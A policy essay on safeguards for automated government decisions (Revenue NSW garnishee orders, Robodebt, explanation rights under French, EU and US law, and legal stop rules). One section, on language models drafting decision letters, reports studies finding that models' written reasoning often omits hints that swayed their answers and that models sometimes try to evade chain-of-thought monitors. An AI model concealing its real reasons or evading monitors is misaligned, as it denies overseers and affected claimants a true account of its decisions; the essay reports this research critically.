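By mid-2014 the Ombudsman had suggested that Revenue NSW always leave some money in a debtor's account. The agency began doing so in August 2016, with a minimum of A$447.70. The minimum rises with prices and reached A$587.50 in April 2024. At that minimum, the bank can take only A$112.50 from someone who owes A$400 and has A$700 in the account, and nothing if they have A$500.

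The floor protects someone who has never told the government anything about herself. It also protects people who don't need it, but only up to the same modest amount.

But one floor can't suit every household. Suppose a father receives his monthly pay of A$1,800 and owes A$1,200 in rent two days later. If he has A$2,000 in unpaid fines and an order arrives between those dates, it can take A$1,212.50 and leave him unable to pay the rent. The floor also applies to a lump sum in the same way as to any other money. One woman had got her pension fund to release savings early because of hardship, and Revenue NSW then took money from the account that held them.

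For people on benefits, federal law protects an amount that is more sensitive to their circumstances than the state minimum. The protected amount is the total welfare payments that reached the account in the past four weeks, minus what the person withdrew in that time. Someone who received A$1,600 and withdrew A$700 keeps A$900, well above the state minimum. Only the bank can calculate this amount, since Revenue NSW doesn't see the account.

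Both floors therefore depend on banks following the rules, and the Ombudsman still receives complaints that banks have taken too much. In 2021 Revenue NSW regarded compliance with the federal rule as the banks' responsibility and did not check it. The Ombudsman later recommended that every order remind the bank of the federal limit, and the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all the recommendations.

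A monetary floor also works only for actions that an agency can take in part. An agency can't partly cancel a visa, so the nearest equivalent for such actions is a minimum time before they take effect, such as a fixed notice period, with a phone call for everyone.

### A model that predicts hardship

In September 2018 Revenue NSW added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and keep them off the nightly list. It was trained on 250,000 files and about 60,000 people whom the agency already considered vulnerable. Its inputs include age, the size of the debt, past payment plans, time in prison, whether the address is public housing and how poor the area is. If the model estimates a 35% or greater chance that a person is vulnerable, the program issues no order. A hardship team may then contact the person to offer a payment plan, a way of working off the fine or, in some cases,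 a write-off.

In November 2018, Revenue NSW's model spared about 2,800 people who together owed up to A$27 million. Revenue NSW also had a financial reason to want the model, because the agency collected less from vulnerable people and spent more on handling their refunds.

The agency reports that the model is 96% accurate, but it is unclear what that figure measures. The Ombudsman's 2021 account describes it as accuracy in telling whether a person is vulnerable. Known vulnerable people made up about 1.5% of the agency's 4 million records, so a model that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98.5% of those records. The 2024 account seems to describe the share of people the model flagged among those whom staff would have called vulnerable. That would be a much more useful figure, but it would still measure only agreement with staff.

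According to the 2024 account, staff had assessed the 60,000 as eligible for refunds. Revenue NSW recorded fewer than 6,000 requests for refunds of garnishee orders between mid-2012 and mid-2018, so it must have identified most of the 60,000 by other means. Either way, the model learned from people who had come to the agency's attention. Someone too ill or ashamed to call was probably labelled as not vulnerable in the data, and the model learned to leave people like her on the list.

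The cut-off also looks high. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about a third of the people who score 34% are vulnerable, and the program still takes their money. Under the cost rule, a 35% cut-off is right if an order against a vulnerable person does about 1.9 times as much harm as wrongly sparing someone else (0.65 divided by 0.35). If it does ten times as much harm, the cut-off should be about 9%. Wrongly sparing someone only means the agency must collect the fine another way.

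The timing of the changes gives some idea of what each achieved.

| Financial year | What changed | Refund requests | Complaints to the Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Fully automated orders began | 1,963 | 214 |
| 2016–17 | Minimum balance | 870 | 118 |
| 2017–18 | No major change | 677 | 96 |
| 2018–19 | Predictive model, then approval by an official | 557 | 40 |
| 2019–20 | System suspended from late March | 431 | 28 |

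Refund requests fell by 56% in the floor's first year and by 18% in the model's, which favours the floor. Complaints fell by 45% and 58% respectively, which slightly favours the model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the floor or the model, because while the first investigation was under way the agency also stopped charging A$65 for every order and told staff to consider each person's circumstances before deciding on a refund. The figures also count only people who requested a refund or complained.

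### Robodebt's vulnerability indicators

Markers can record things that no model would predict, but only if someone enters them. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on "vulnerability indicators" that already existed for job seekers. They covered mental illness, cognitive impairment, illness or injury needing frequent treatment, addiction, homelessness, a recent traumatic break-up, and serious difficulty with language or reading. The welfare department was supposed to send people with an indicator a letter asking them to phone, instead of directing them to the online system. Staff could then help with the review or complete it for them. The department treated people in remote areas and people who needed an interpreter the same way.

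In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called this sensible but listed several weaknesses. Getting an indicator took a long and complicated assessment, and staff might not recognise when someone needed one. The assessment could focus on whether a person was able to look for work rather than whether they could dispute a debt online. Robodebt also applied to former recipients, and someone who fell ill after leaving benefits might have no indicator.

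The minister Alan Tudge made a simpler promise in public. LJ's freedom of information request, *Information on vulnerability index definition and number with this marker*, quotes him as telling an interviewer that people with an indicator "will not be sent any sort of notice". The World Socialist Web Site (2020) reported that the government later admitted collecting more than A$15 million from 9,149 people with an indicator, or about A$1,640 each. The indicators therefore did not prevent collection, although we can't tell from these figures how many of those people had received help first.

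The royal commission into the scheme found that staff had applied the indicators inconsistently and that many indicators had lapsed, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Bill Shorten, a later minister, told parliament that homeless people and people fleeing domestic violence had received no extra support when the scheme began. He made the claim while attacking his opponents, in a speech reproduced in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

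The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that any exclusion be written into the program's technical specification unless there was a technical reason not to. The commission also recommended that files record anything that affects a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, whether or not that person has to look for work. These indicators should never expire automatically, and staff should speak to the person before removing one. The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

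### When the contractor knows and the official does not

Even an accurate record is useless if it doesn't reach the person making the decision. In Australia, contractors help unemployed people find work and record a demerit when someone misses an appointment or fails to meet another requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, officials at Services Australia, the federal agency that pays benefits, assess whether the person can meet the requirements. If they decide she can, she enters a "penalty zone", where she can lose the benefit for further failures.

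The contractor may have known the job seeker for months, but the official has usually never met her. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that contractors passed on minimal, generic background information. In the cases investigators examined, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue their own case and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives.

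Between July and September 2024, Services Australia made 3,820 of these assessments and found 51% of the people unable to meet their requirements. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. So about 1,170 people stayed out of the penalty zone mainly because of what they disclosed in the interview. Some may never have told the contractor, and others may have told a contractor who didn't record it or pass it on. The figures don't separate these two groups or show how many of the other 1,870 people had a similar problem but didn't disclose it.

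Vulnerability markers often failed to protect people even when they were on file. Of the 964 job seekers whose payments the government unlawfully cancelled between 2022 and 2024, 24% had at least one marker. To work as a stop condition, a marker should block any penalty until the contractor has sent its full record and the official has discussed it with the job seeker. An empty record should count as missing information, because it doesn't show that the job seeker is coping.

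The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended better records. It also recommended that job seekers in the penalty zone ideally get five days to make contact or give a reason before the system automatically suspends their payments. This delay would help people whose problems nobody had recorded.

### Disputes about marking and exempting people

Agencies need sensitive data to identify vulnerable people. Revenue NSW's model draws on prison records and public housing addresses, and the agency introduced it without telling the public. Agencies can also use such labels to control people. Under a policy called income management, Australia restricts how some welfare recipients may spend their money. *Vulnerability* (2018), an article on social security law, notes that the policy covered A$273.2 million of payments in 2016–17. Supporters of marking can reply that a file needn't contain a diagnosis. An official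 can follow the note "Phone before acting" without knowing that Dora has depression. The law could also bar agencies from using the marker for any other purpose. A floor avoids the problem because it doesn't require agencies to identify who is vulnerable.

A vulnerability marker usually requires people to disclose their hardship, and those who most need protection may be least able to do so. The usual argument for relying on disclosure is that it leaves the choice with them, whereas a model labels people without asking. That justifies letting people refuse a marker, but not treating silence as proof that they are fine. Before it acts, an agency can ask everyone the same short question, such as whether losing this money would stop them paying for food or rent, and still apply a minimum level of protection to people who don't answer.

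Markers also go out of date. If they never expire, as the royal commission wanted, files will fill up with old ones and staff may start to ignore markers altogether. A review date solves most of this if it prompts staff to call the person instead of deleting the marker. Removing a marker a year too early is worse than keeping it a year too long, because the person may lose the money they need for rent, while an outdated marker only leads to a few unnecessary phone calls.

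Finally, people may claim hardship to avoid paying. New South Wales gave its collectors these powers because so many people ignored their fines, and drivers who pay on time can reasonably resent those who don't. But people still owe the fine after an exemption from a garnishee order or a hardship refund. The agency can accept a person's word for a short pause and ask for documents before it writes off a large sum. People could also protect more of their savings by splitting them between accounts, since the floor seems to apply to each account separately. With three accounts, they could protect at most A$1,762.50.

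The published figures don't show what the protections cost the state. Revenue NSW collected A$10.1 million through garnishee orders in 2012–13 and A$11.5 million in 2019–20. Both the floor and the model were in place in the later year, and the system was shut for its last three months. Revenue NSW almost certainly sent far more orders that year, so it may have collected less per order.

### What would settle the choice

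Whether to flag vulnerable people or limit automated actions depends mainly on how much of the harm falls on people whom no file or model identifies. Revenue NSW could measure this by interviewing a random sample of 400 people whose money it had taken. Interviewers would have to reach them within a few weeks, in person if necessary, and ask whether they had gone without food or medicine, or missed rent, because of the order.

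Suppose 60 of them had. If 50 of the 60 had ordinary files and low scores, better markers would help few people, and the government should raise the floor. If 50 had scored just under 35%, or had a marker at another agency, the government already had most of the information it needed. It should lower the cut-off or, with people's consent, share the markers.

A trial could compare limiting the action with marking people to exclude from it. The agency would randomly give some debtors a floor of A$587.50 and others A$1,000, and within each group exclude some people at a score of 35% and others at 10%. After a year, it would compare how much money it had collected and how many people had gone without essentials. If the higher floor prevented most of the harm and delayed payment by only a few months, limiting the action would be better. Marking would be better if the higher floor let many people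 who could easily pay avoid paying, while the lower cut-off protected just as many of those who couldn't.

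## Outputs nobody can explain

Suppose the agency has the right Dora, nobody disputes its records, and she could manage for a while without the money. But it has suspended her payments because her risk score is 87 out of 100 and its cut-off is 80, and when she phones to ask why, the official can't explain the score. The program may well be right, but if it is wrong, neither of them can tell from the score.

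### Why there is no explanation

Sometimes nobody can explain the output. A neural network trained on a million claims may reach 87 through millions of small calculations, and Dora would learn nothing from a printout of them. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) distinguishes this kind of software from complicated software that an expert could explain, and from software whose owner keeps the method private. If an agency can't explain its decisions only because it lacks an expert, it can hire one.

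In other cases the supplier could explain the output but refuses because competitors might copy the method. Sometimes the agency knows the criteria but keeps them from the public so that cheats can't adapt, as the DWP does with some of the criteria for its new selection model.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes that complexity and trade secrecy both prevent the people affected from seeing the reasons for a decision. But the agency needs a different restart condition for each.

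| Why there is no explanation | Who could provide one | What should end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands the output | Possibly no one | An official decides on evidence other than the score |
| The supplier withholds the method | The supplier, if a contract or court compels it | The supplier discloses enough to check the result, or an official decides without it |
| The agency hides its criteria | The agency, at any time | The person gets the grounds and facts of her own case, and a court can see the rest |

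### France's limit on algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 a group of French senators challenged a law that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise the rules it applied, so the administration would no longer know the rules behind its decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but only because it found that the law contained strict limits.

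A French agency must define the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance. Its decision must mention the algorithm, and anyone affected can ask for its main characteristics. If the agency can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a secret protected by the administrative code, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. The code also protects the detection and prevention of offences, so an agency that keeps its fraud criteria secret must base its decision on something else as well. The agency also may not decide by algorithm alone when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, or when someone appeals to the agency.

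The Conseil constitutionnel also required the agency to keep enough control of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in terms she can understand how the algorithm processed her case. The Conseil concluded that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

A model that engineers train once, test and then freeze doesn't revise its own rules, but it would still have to meet the requirement of a detailed, intelligible explanation. The model that gave Dora her 87 would probably fail that requirement. The weak point is the word "sole", because an agency can avoid these limits by having an official nominally approve the decision. The same loophole weakens Article 22 of the GDPR.

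### The EU's limit on screening air passengers

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian case about airline booking data. Under an EU directive, police units screen passengers against databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

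The Court gave two reasons besides the wording. The directive requires a person to review every match, which a reviewer can't do without finding out why the program flagged the passenger. The passenger also can't show a court that the result was discriminatory if nobody knows what produced it.

The Court then set out what the review must involve. Officers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in a serious crime, and they must keep records. They may not pass a match on if they find no reasonable suspicion or have reason to think the result is discriminatory. An authority that later takes action must prefer the result of the human review to the program's. This halts action on each match until it passes human review, and the error rate shows why the Court wanted such a rule. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may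 go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) cites a European Commission figure that five in six of the people flagged by the analysis were wrongly identified.

It is unclear how far the limit on self-learning reaches. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning only under very strict conditions. On a narrower reading, it bars only systems that keep changing after their launch without anyone checking. Gerards points out that a frozen model soon goes out of date because it can't adapt to new data. She also doubts that human judgement solves the problem, since officers have their own stereotypes and may be no easier to understand than the program. She has more confidence in the Court's demands for records, clear review criteria and access for judges.

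### What counts as an explanation under the GDPR

Neither ruling gives much detail about what a good explanation contains. The CJEU gave more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. When she asked how, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which gave her nothing to check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

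An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the company should disclose the data about her that it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought it should also supply a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

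According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result may be a good way to explain. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally refused access where it would reveal a trade secret.

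The GDPR also binds public bodies, so a benefits agency that automates a decision owes Dora the same explanation. It can't use its supplier's contract as an excuse for not giving one. But like the right to restrict contested data, the right to an explanation may help her only after her payments have stopped. An agency could turn it into a stop condition by barring the program from suspending anyone's payments until the explanation is on file.

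### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by software. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies to decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits. A person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A simple matching rule like the one that first caught Dora would probably fall outside the Act, because software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI under it.

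On the most natural reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The delay the European Commission proposed in 2025 became law in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to that regulation, lists 11 changes. One moves the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but none of them concerns Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) likewise shows the Act's general application date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates.

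An agency could still argue that it owes no explanations before December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the delay in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the delayed part. The Act also has separate transitional rules for systems already on the market, which may delay the duty further for an agency's older software. Courts will have to settle both points. Until they do, an agency would be unwise to build a system on the assumption that nobody can ask it for reasons.

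### Idaho's care budgets

American courts have reached similar results through the constitutional right to due process, in cases about software much simpler than a neural network. Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011, many budgets fell. When families asked why, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A group of families sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

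Once the families' lawyers and experts could examine the formula, they found it was badly made. The state had discarded about two thirds of its original records because of errors and implausible entries, and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the federal district court in Idaho held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state's notices and appeals gave people no fair chance to challenge those results. It ordered the state to test the formula regularly, improve its notices, set standards for appeals and ensure that participants had suitable representatives. An injunction had meanwhile barred the state from using the inadequate notices to cut budgets. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

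The formula could therefore have been explained all along. Because it was kept secret, people who might have noticed its flaws could not examine it, and an appeal against a single budget could hardly have exposed the missing records.

### Houston's teacher ratings

In Houston, the school district rated teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with a statistical prediction, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. The district didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert, who got limited access during their lawsuit, could not reproduce a score.

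The scores also depended on each other, so correcting one teacher's score could change those of her colleagues. The district cited this as a reason not to correct errors once the analysis was complete. A teacher could have proved that the district had credited her with another class's results and still not had her score corrected.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that a jury could find that the district violated procedural due process, because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court let that claim go to trial and rejected the others, including a claim that the scores were irrational. It therefore issued no order against the scores. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

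The court ruled that SAS could keep its method a trade secret, but if the district couldn't give teachers due process while using secret scores, the remedy was to end the policy of using those scores for dismissals. An agency can apply the same rule without waiting for a lawsuit, by halting any adverse action based on a result that its supplier won't let anyone check.

### A test of whether an output is explained

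These cases suggest a test an agency can apply before it takes an adverse action. An official should be able to name the legal ground for the action, the facts the system used, and a change in those facts that would alter the result. She should also be able to reproduce the result from the stored records. If she can't do all four, the action halts.

The travel rule that first flagged Dora passes easily. The legal ground is a long absence from the country, and the facts are a departure in March and no recorded return. Evidence that she cancelled the flight would change the result, and an official could apply the rule by hand in a minute. The suspension is still wrong because the record is wrong, but Dora knows exactly what to dispute, and the stop condition for contested data then applies.

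Rule-based software can fail the test too. Colorado's benefits system cut off cancer patients by applying limits that were not in any statute, so an official who was asked for the legal basis could not have cited one.

The risk score is harder. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Dora's score of 87 comes from only four factors and the agency suspends anyone who scores above 80.

| Factor | Points | Score without it |
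|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight with no return | 35 | 52 |
| No current payroll record | 30 | 57 |
| Address changed in the past year | 12 | 75 |
| Claimed online | 10 | 77 |

Removing any one factor brings her below the cut-off. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have kept her benefit if she had claimed on paper. That explains the score, but it is a poor reason for taking her money, since nobody loses the right to child benefit by claiming online. The official must therefore name a change that matters under the law. A real model has far more variables, and they interact, but a computer can often find such changes by altering the inputs and running the model again.

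The score also fails on the legal ground, because no benefit law ends entitlement at 80 points. At most, the score shows that people like Dora have often emigrated, but her entitlement depends on whether she has. The agency may use the score to decide whose file to open, as long as the payment continues. Before suspending anyone, an official has to establish from evidence that the person is absent, and the official's reasons then have to pass the test.

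To reproduce the score, the agency needs to keep the model version it used and the inputs as they stood that night. If the model updates weekly and the agency keeps only the latest version, then in November the agency will be defending a decision it can no longer reproduce.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model that reads Dora's file could produce a letter that appears to meet every requirement. The letter cites the right section of the law, mentions the flight and the missing payslips, and lists what she needs to send. But the letter is also an output of the model, and it may leave out whatever led the model to its conclusion.

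In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In a benefits file, the hint might be a foreign surname or a colleague's note that the claimant "seems evasive".

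The third part of the test, naming the change that would alter the result, is particularly hard for language models. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had models make predictions about people from a few facts and then say what change would reverse each prediction. The models usually named a change that worked but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to name one that was too small. Dora might be told by letter to send a year of payslips when one would be enough, or she might send the single payslip requested and be refused again.

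Newer results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the same model will do in a slightly different case. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, by 11% to 37% on a scale where 100% would mean perfect prediction. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. At that rate, if an agency sent 10,000 letters containing a model's explanation, 500 to 1,500 people could be preparing their appeals against the wrong reason.

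The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when they can't do the task without writing out their working. This gives some reason to trust the written steps of a long benefit calculation. It gives less reason to expect those steps to reveal prejudice, because a surname can sway a model without any written working.

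Officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and in Dora's own case perhaps software needn't do better. If the letter cites a five-month absence and an official confirms it from a second source, the suspension has a lawful basis, whatever led the model to recommend it. But the letter can't show whether the model recommended suspension for other claimants with the same absence. An agency can check for unequal treatment by taking several hundred past cases, changing only the surname, and running the model again. It should also run the model without the fact that the letter cites. If the model still recommends suspension without the travel record, that record wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

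For the fourth part of the test, the agency has to store the exact model, instructions and file, and run the case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If only 12 of 20 runs produce "suspend", the case should halt. A supplier may withdraw a rented model before the appeal, so the agency should address this in the contract.

The safest arrangement is for the model to find the evidence and the official to give the reasons. If the model points out that a payslip on page 40 contradicts the travel record, the official can check page 40 herself without needing to know how the model found it.

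### Secrecy to deter fraud

An agency that hides its criteria can pass the test internally, because its officials know the reasons. It has a reasonable argument for not telling Dora, because if emigrants learned that the program looks for an outbound flight with no return, some would book a cheap return ticket and never use it. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions*, guidance from a European research project, accepts secrecy that stops people from gaming a system, provided that independent certifiers can still check the system. It also says that people don't need to know in detail how a system works, only how it could harm their interests.

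That is a much better reason to hide how the agency selects cases than to hide why it took someone's money. The agency can keep its cut-off and the weight of each factor secret and still tell Dora that it has a record of her leaving on 14 March and none of her coming back. Once it has mentioned such records in 20,000 letters, it can't keep its use of them secret for long.

In the passenger-data case, the CJEU held that authorities need not show a passenger the criteria or the program while they are still handling her case, but she must understand how the criteria and program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does go to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. She must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. If terrorism screening can work under this rule, child benefit decisions probably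 can too.

A stop condition for secret criteria should also have an expiry date. Every year, someone outside the agency could check whether publishing a criterion would help anyone cheat. Some criteria, such as years of tax payments, are too expensive to fake, so revealing them would do little harm. Others may be secret mainly because they would embarrass the agency, as Idaho's formula should have embarrassed the state.

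### The case for accuracy without individual reasons

Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks American law requires much less than this test. Agencies have never had to give exhaustive reasons. In his view, an agency can usually meet its duty by describing the algorithm's type, its purpose and the data it processes, and by showing through proper testing that it works at least as well as the current process. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. American courts have long deferred to agencies on such technical questions.

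This view is attractive because, if an unexplained model makes half as many mistakes as the officials it replaces, insisting on reasons means accepting twice as many wrongful suspensions. Abiri also accepts that an agency can't always explain each output, and suggests substitutes such as published principles for the whole system and a predictable way to get a second look. But he would add a short letter with reasons when the consequences are significant, and a suspended benefit is surely significant for most families.

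Berman (2018), in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, argues that a model that is right 99% of the time could sometimes still be incompatible with the rule of law, because people need to know the rules to plan their lives and errors that come from correlations fall on people arbitrarily. Writing about policing and national security, she would let officials use machine learning where the law gives them wide discretion and mistakes do little harm, but not for decisions that the law tightly constrains. In Dora's case, this fits fairly well with the German rule, although it looks like the reverse because the German rule keeps software out of discretionary decisions. Under Berman's argument, officials could use a model to help choose whose file to open, but not to determine whether Dora meets the legal conditions for her benefit.

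The thermometer comparison is weaker than it seems, because a thermometer measures what the food rule is about and the company can check it against a second one. Dora's risk score doesn't measure whether she is abroad, and she has no second score to compare it with. Coglianese's argument is much stronger for software that reads a fact directly, such as a program that transcribes a date from a scanned passport. In that case, the agency only needs to show that the program is accurate and let people see the passport.

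The trade-off between accuracy and giving reasons may also be smaller than the argument assumes. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The two were about equally accurate. An agency should run a similar comparison before accepting that it must choose between accuracy and giving reasons.

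If an unexplained model is more accurate than an explainable one, the choice between them depends on how many mistakes people can get corrected. Suppose the unexplained model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 suspensions and the explainable one in 800. If only 10% of the people wrongly suspended by the unexplained model manage to prove it, 450 mistakes remain. The explainable model leaves fewer if more than 350 of its 800 mistakes (about 44%) are corrected. It still causes more hardship before those corrections are made, unless the agency sends its reasons and waits for an answer before it stops any money.

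Nobody seems to know these correction rates for benefit suspensions, but an agency could measure them in a trial of 2,000 flagged claimants, paying all of them throughout. Half would get a letter with the specific facts and the change that would clear them, and the other half would get a general account of the system and its accuracy. Officials would then establish the truth in every case. If the general letter helped nearly as many of the wrongly flagged people to clear themselves, Coglianese's position would be much stronger, and agencies could focus on testing. If the specific letter helped several times as many, an agency that sends only the general one is missing mistakes it could have found. The trial would also show how many people who really had emigrated used the specific letter to avoid detection, which is the best test of the argument for secrecy. The trial wouldn't persuade Berman,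 who objects to unexplained decisions in tightly regulated areas even when nearly all of them are right.

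## Who sets stop rules and what legal force they have

How long a stop rule lasts, and what happens to an agency that ignores it, depend largely on who made it. If an agency ran that trial, found that specific reasons helped people clear themselves, and adopted a rule against suspending anyone who hadn't received them, the rule would protect Dora only as long as the agency's managers chose to keep it. HMRC's payroll check was also a good rule, but it lasted only until officials decided to move it.

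### Five sources of stop rules

The table gives one example of each source. M-25-21 is a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, on federal agencies' use of AI. The grounding order is the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes.

| Source and example | Who makes it | What triggers the halt | What has to stop | If someone ignores it |
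|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: the 1988 matching law | Congress | A match that nobody has verified | Cutting or suspending the payment | Other agencies must stop supplying records |
| Executive directive: M-25-21 | OMB | High-impact AI that lacks required safeguards | Use of the AI | OMB can press the agency, but claimants generally can't sue |
| Regulator's order: the 737 MAX grounding | The FAA | Evidence that the aircraft is unsafe | Flights by the whole fleet | Legal penalties |
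| Court order: the Idaho injunction | A federal judge | A lawsuit over inadequate notices | Budget cuts based on those notices | Contempt of court |
| Internal policy: HMRC's payroll check | HMRC's managers | A current job in Britain | The enquiry and the suspension | Nothing outside HMRC |

A court order has the most direct force, but somebody has to sue first, and the order covers only what it names. In a case Perez describes, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A judge blocked the halt as too broad, and the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first halt. Similarly, a benefits agency barred from using one program could suspend the same people with a slightly different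 one. An order that barred any suspension based on an unconfirmed travel record would be harder to get around.

Regulators can act faster than courts and don't need a claimant. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. China and the European regulator had already grounded it. Airlines could fly each aircraft again only after making the corrections the FAA required.

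Benefits agencies rarely face a regulator with such powers. An ombudsman can usually investigate and recommend, but the agency decides when to comply. Revenue NSW took at least two years to adopt the minimum balance that the NSW Ombudsman had suggested.

### The EU's stop button and duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act contains two stop rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to decide on benefits. The first, Article 14(4)(e), requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

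The article requires a stop button but doesn't require anyone to press it, and it leaves "safe state" undefined. If an official halts a nightly run after the program has suspended 300 people's benefits but before it has queued their letters, the software stops, but those people are left without payments or an explanation. A benefits agency would have to define the safe state as one in which everyone's payments continue, and build the button to restore any payments stopped that night.

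Article 26(5) is the closest thing in the Act to a programme-level stop. It applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator.

The weakness is that the deployer judges for itself whether it has such a reason. Perez finds the same arrangement in most of the laws that set a threshold for stopping AI. HMRC's exercise shows how this can fail, although it was not an AI system. HMRC opened more enquiries than ever just after it realised that it had to act. A duty to stop when 5% of a checked sample is found to be wrong would have left it less discretion.

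The Act's notification rules are written for separate providers and deployers, but an agency that develops its own model is both, so much of the notification consists of the agency informing itself. An agency that substantially modifies a model it has bought also becomes the provider. The original supplier must then give the agency information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help it show that the system complies rather than to help it stop the system.

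Neither article binds a benefits agency yet, because both are among the obligations for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027. Under the 2024 text, older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

The postponement doesn't cover the chapter that gives national regulators their powers, so regulators may be able to act sooner. If a regulator finds that an AI system presents a risk, it must require the operator to correct the system or take it out of service within at most 15 working days. The regulator must step in itself if the operator doesn't act. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

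Dora could complain to the regulator if she thought the agency had broken the Act, but the regulator would only have to take her complaint into account. Fines may not deter the agency much, because each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The simple matching rule that caught her first probably falls outside the Act.

### Two American rules on when agencies must stop

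The trigger in M-25-21 is easier to check than "risk". The memo counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether they get a benefit. It requires safeguards for these uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

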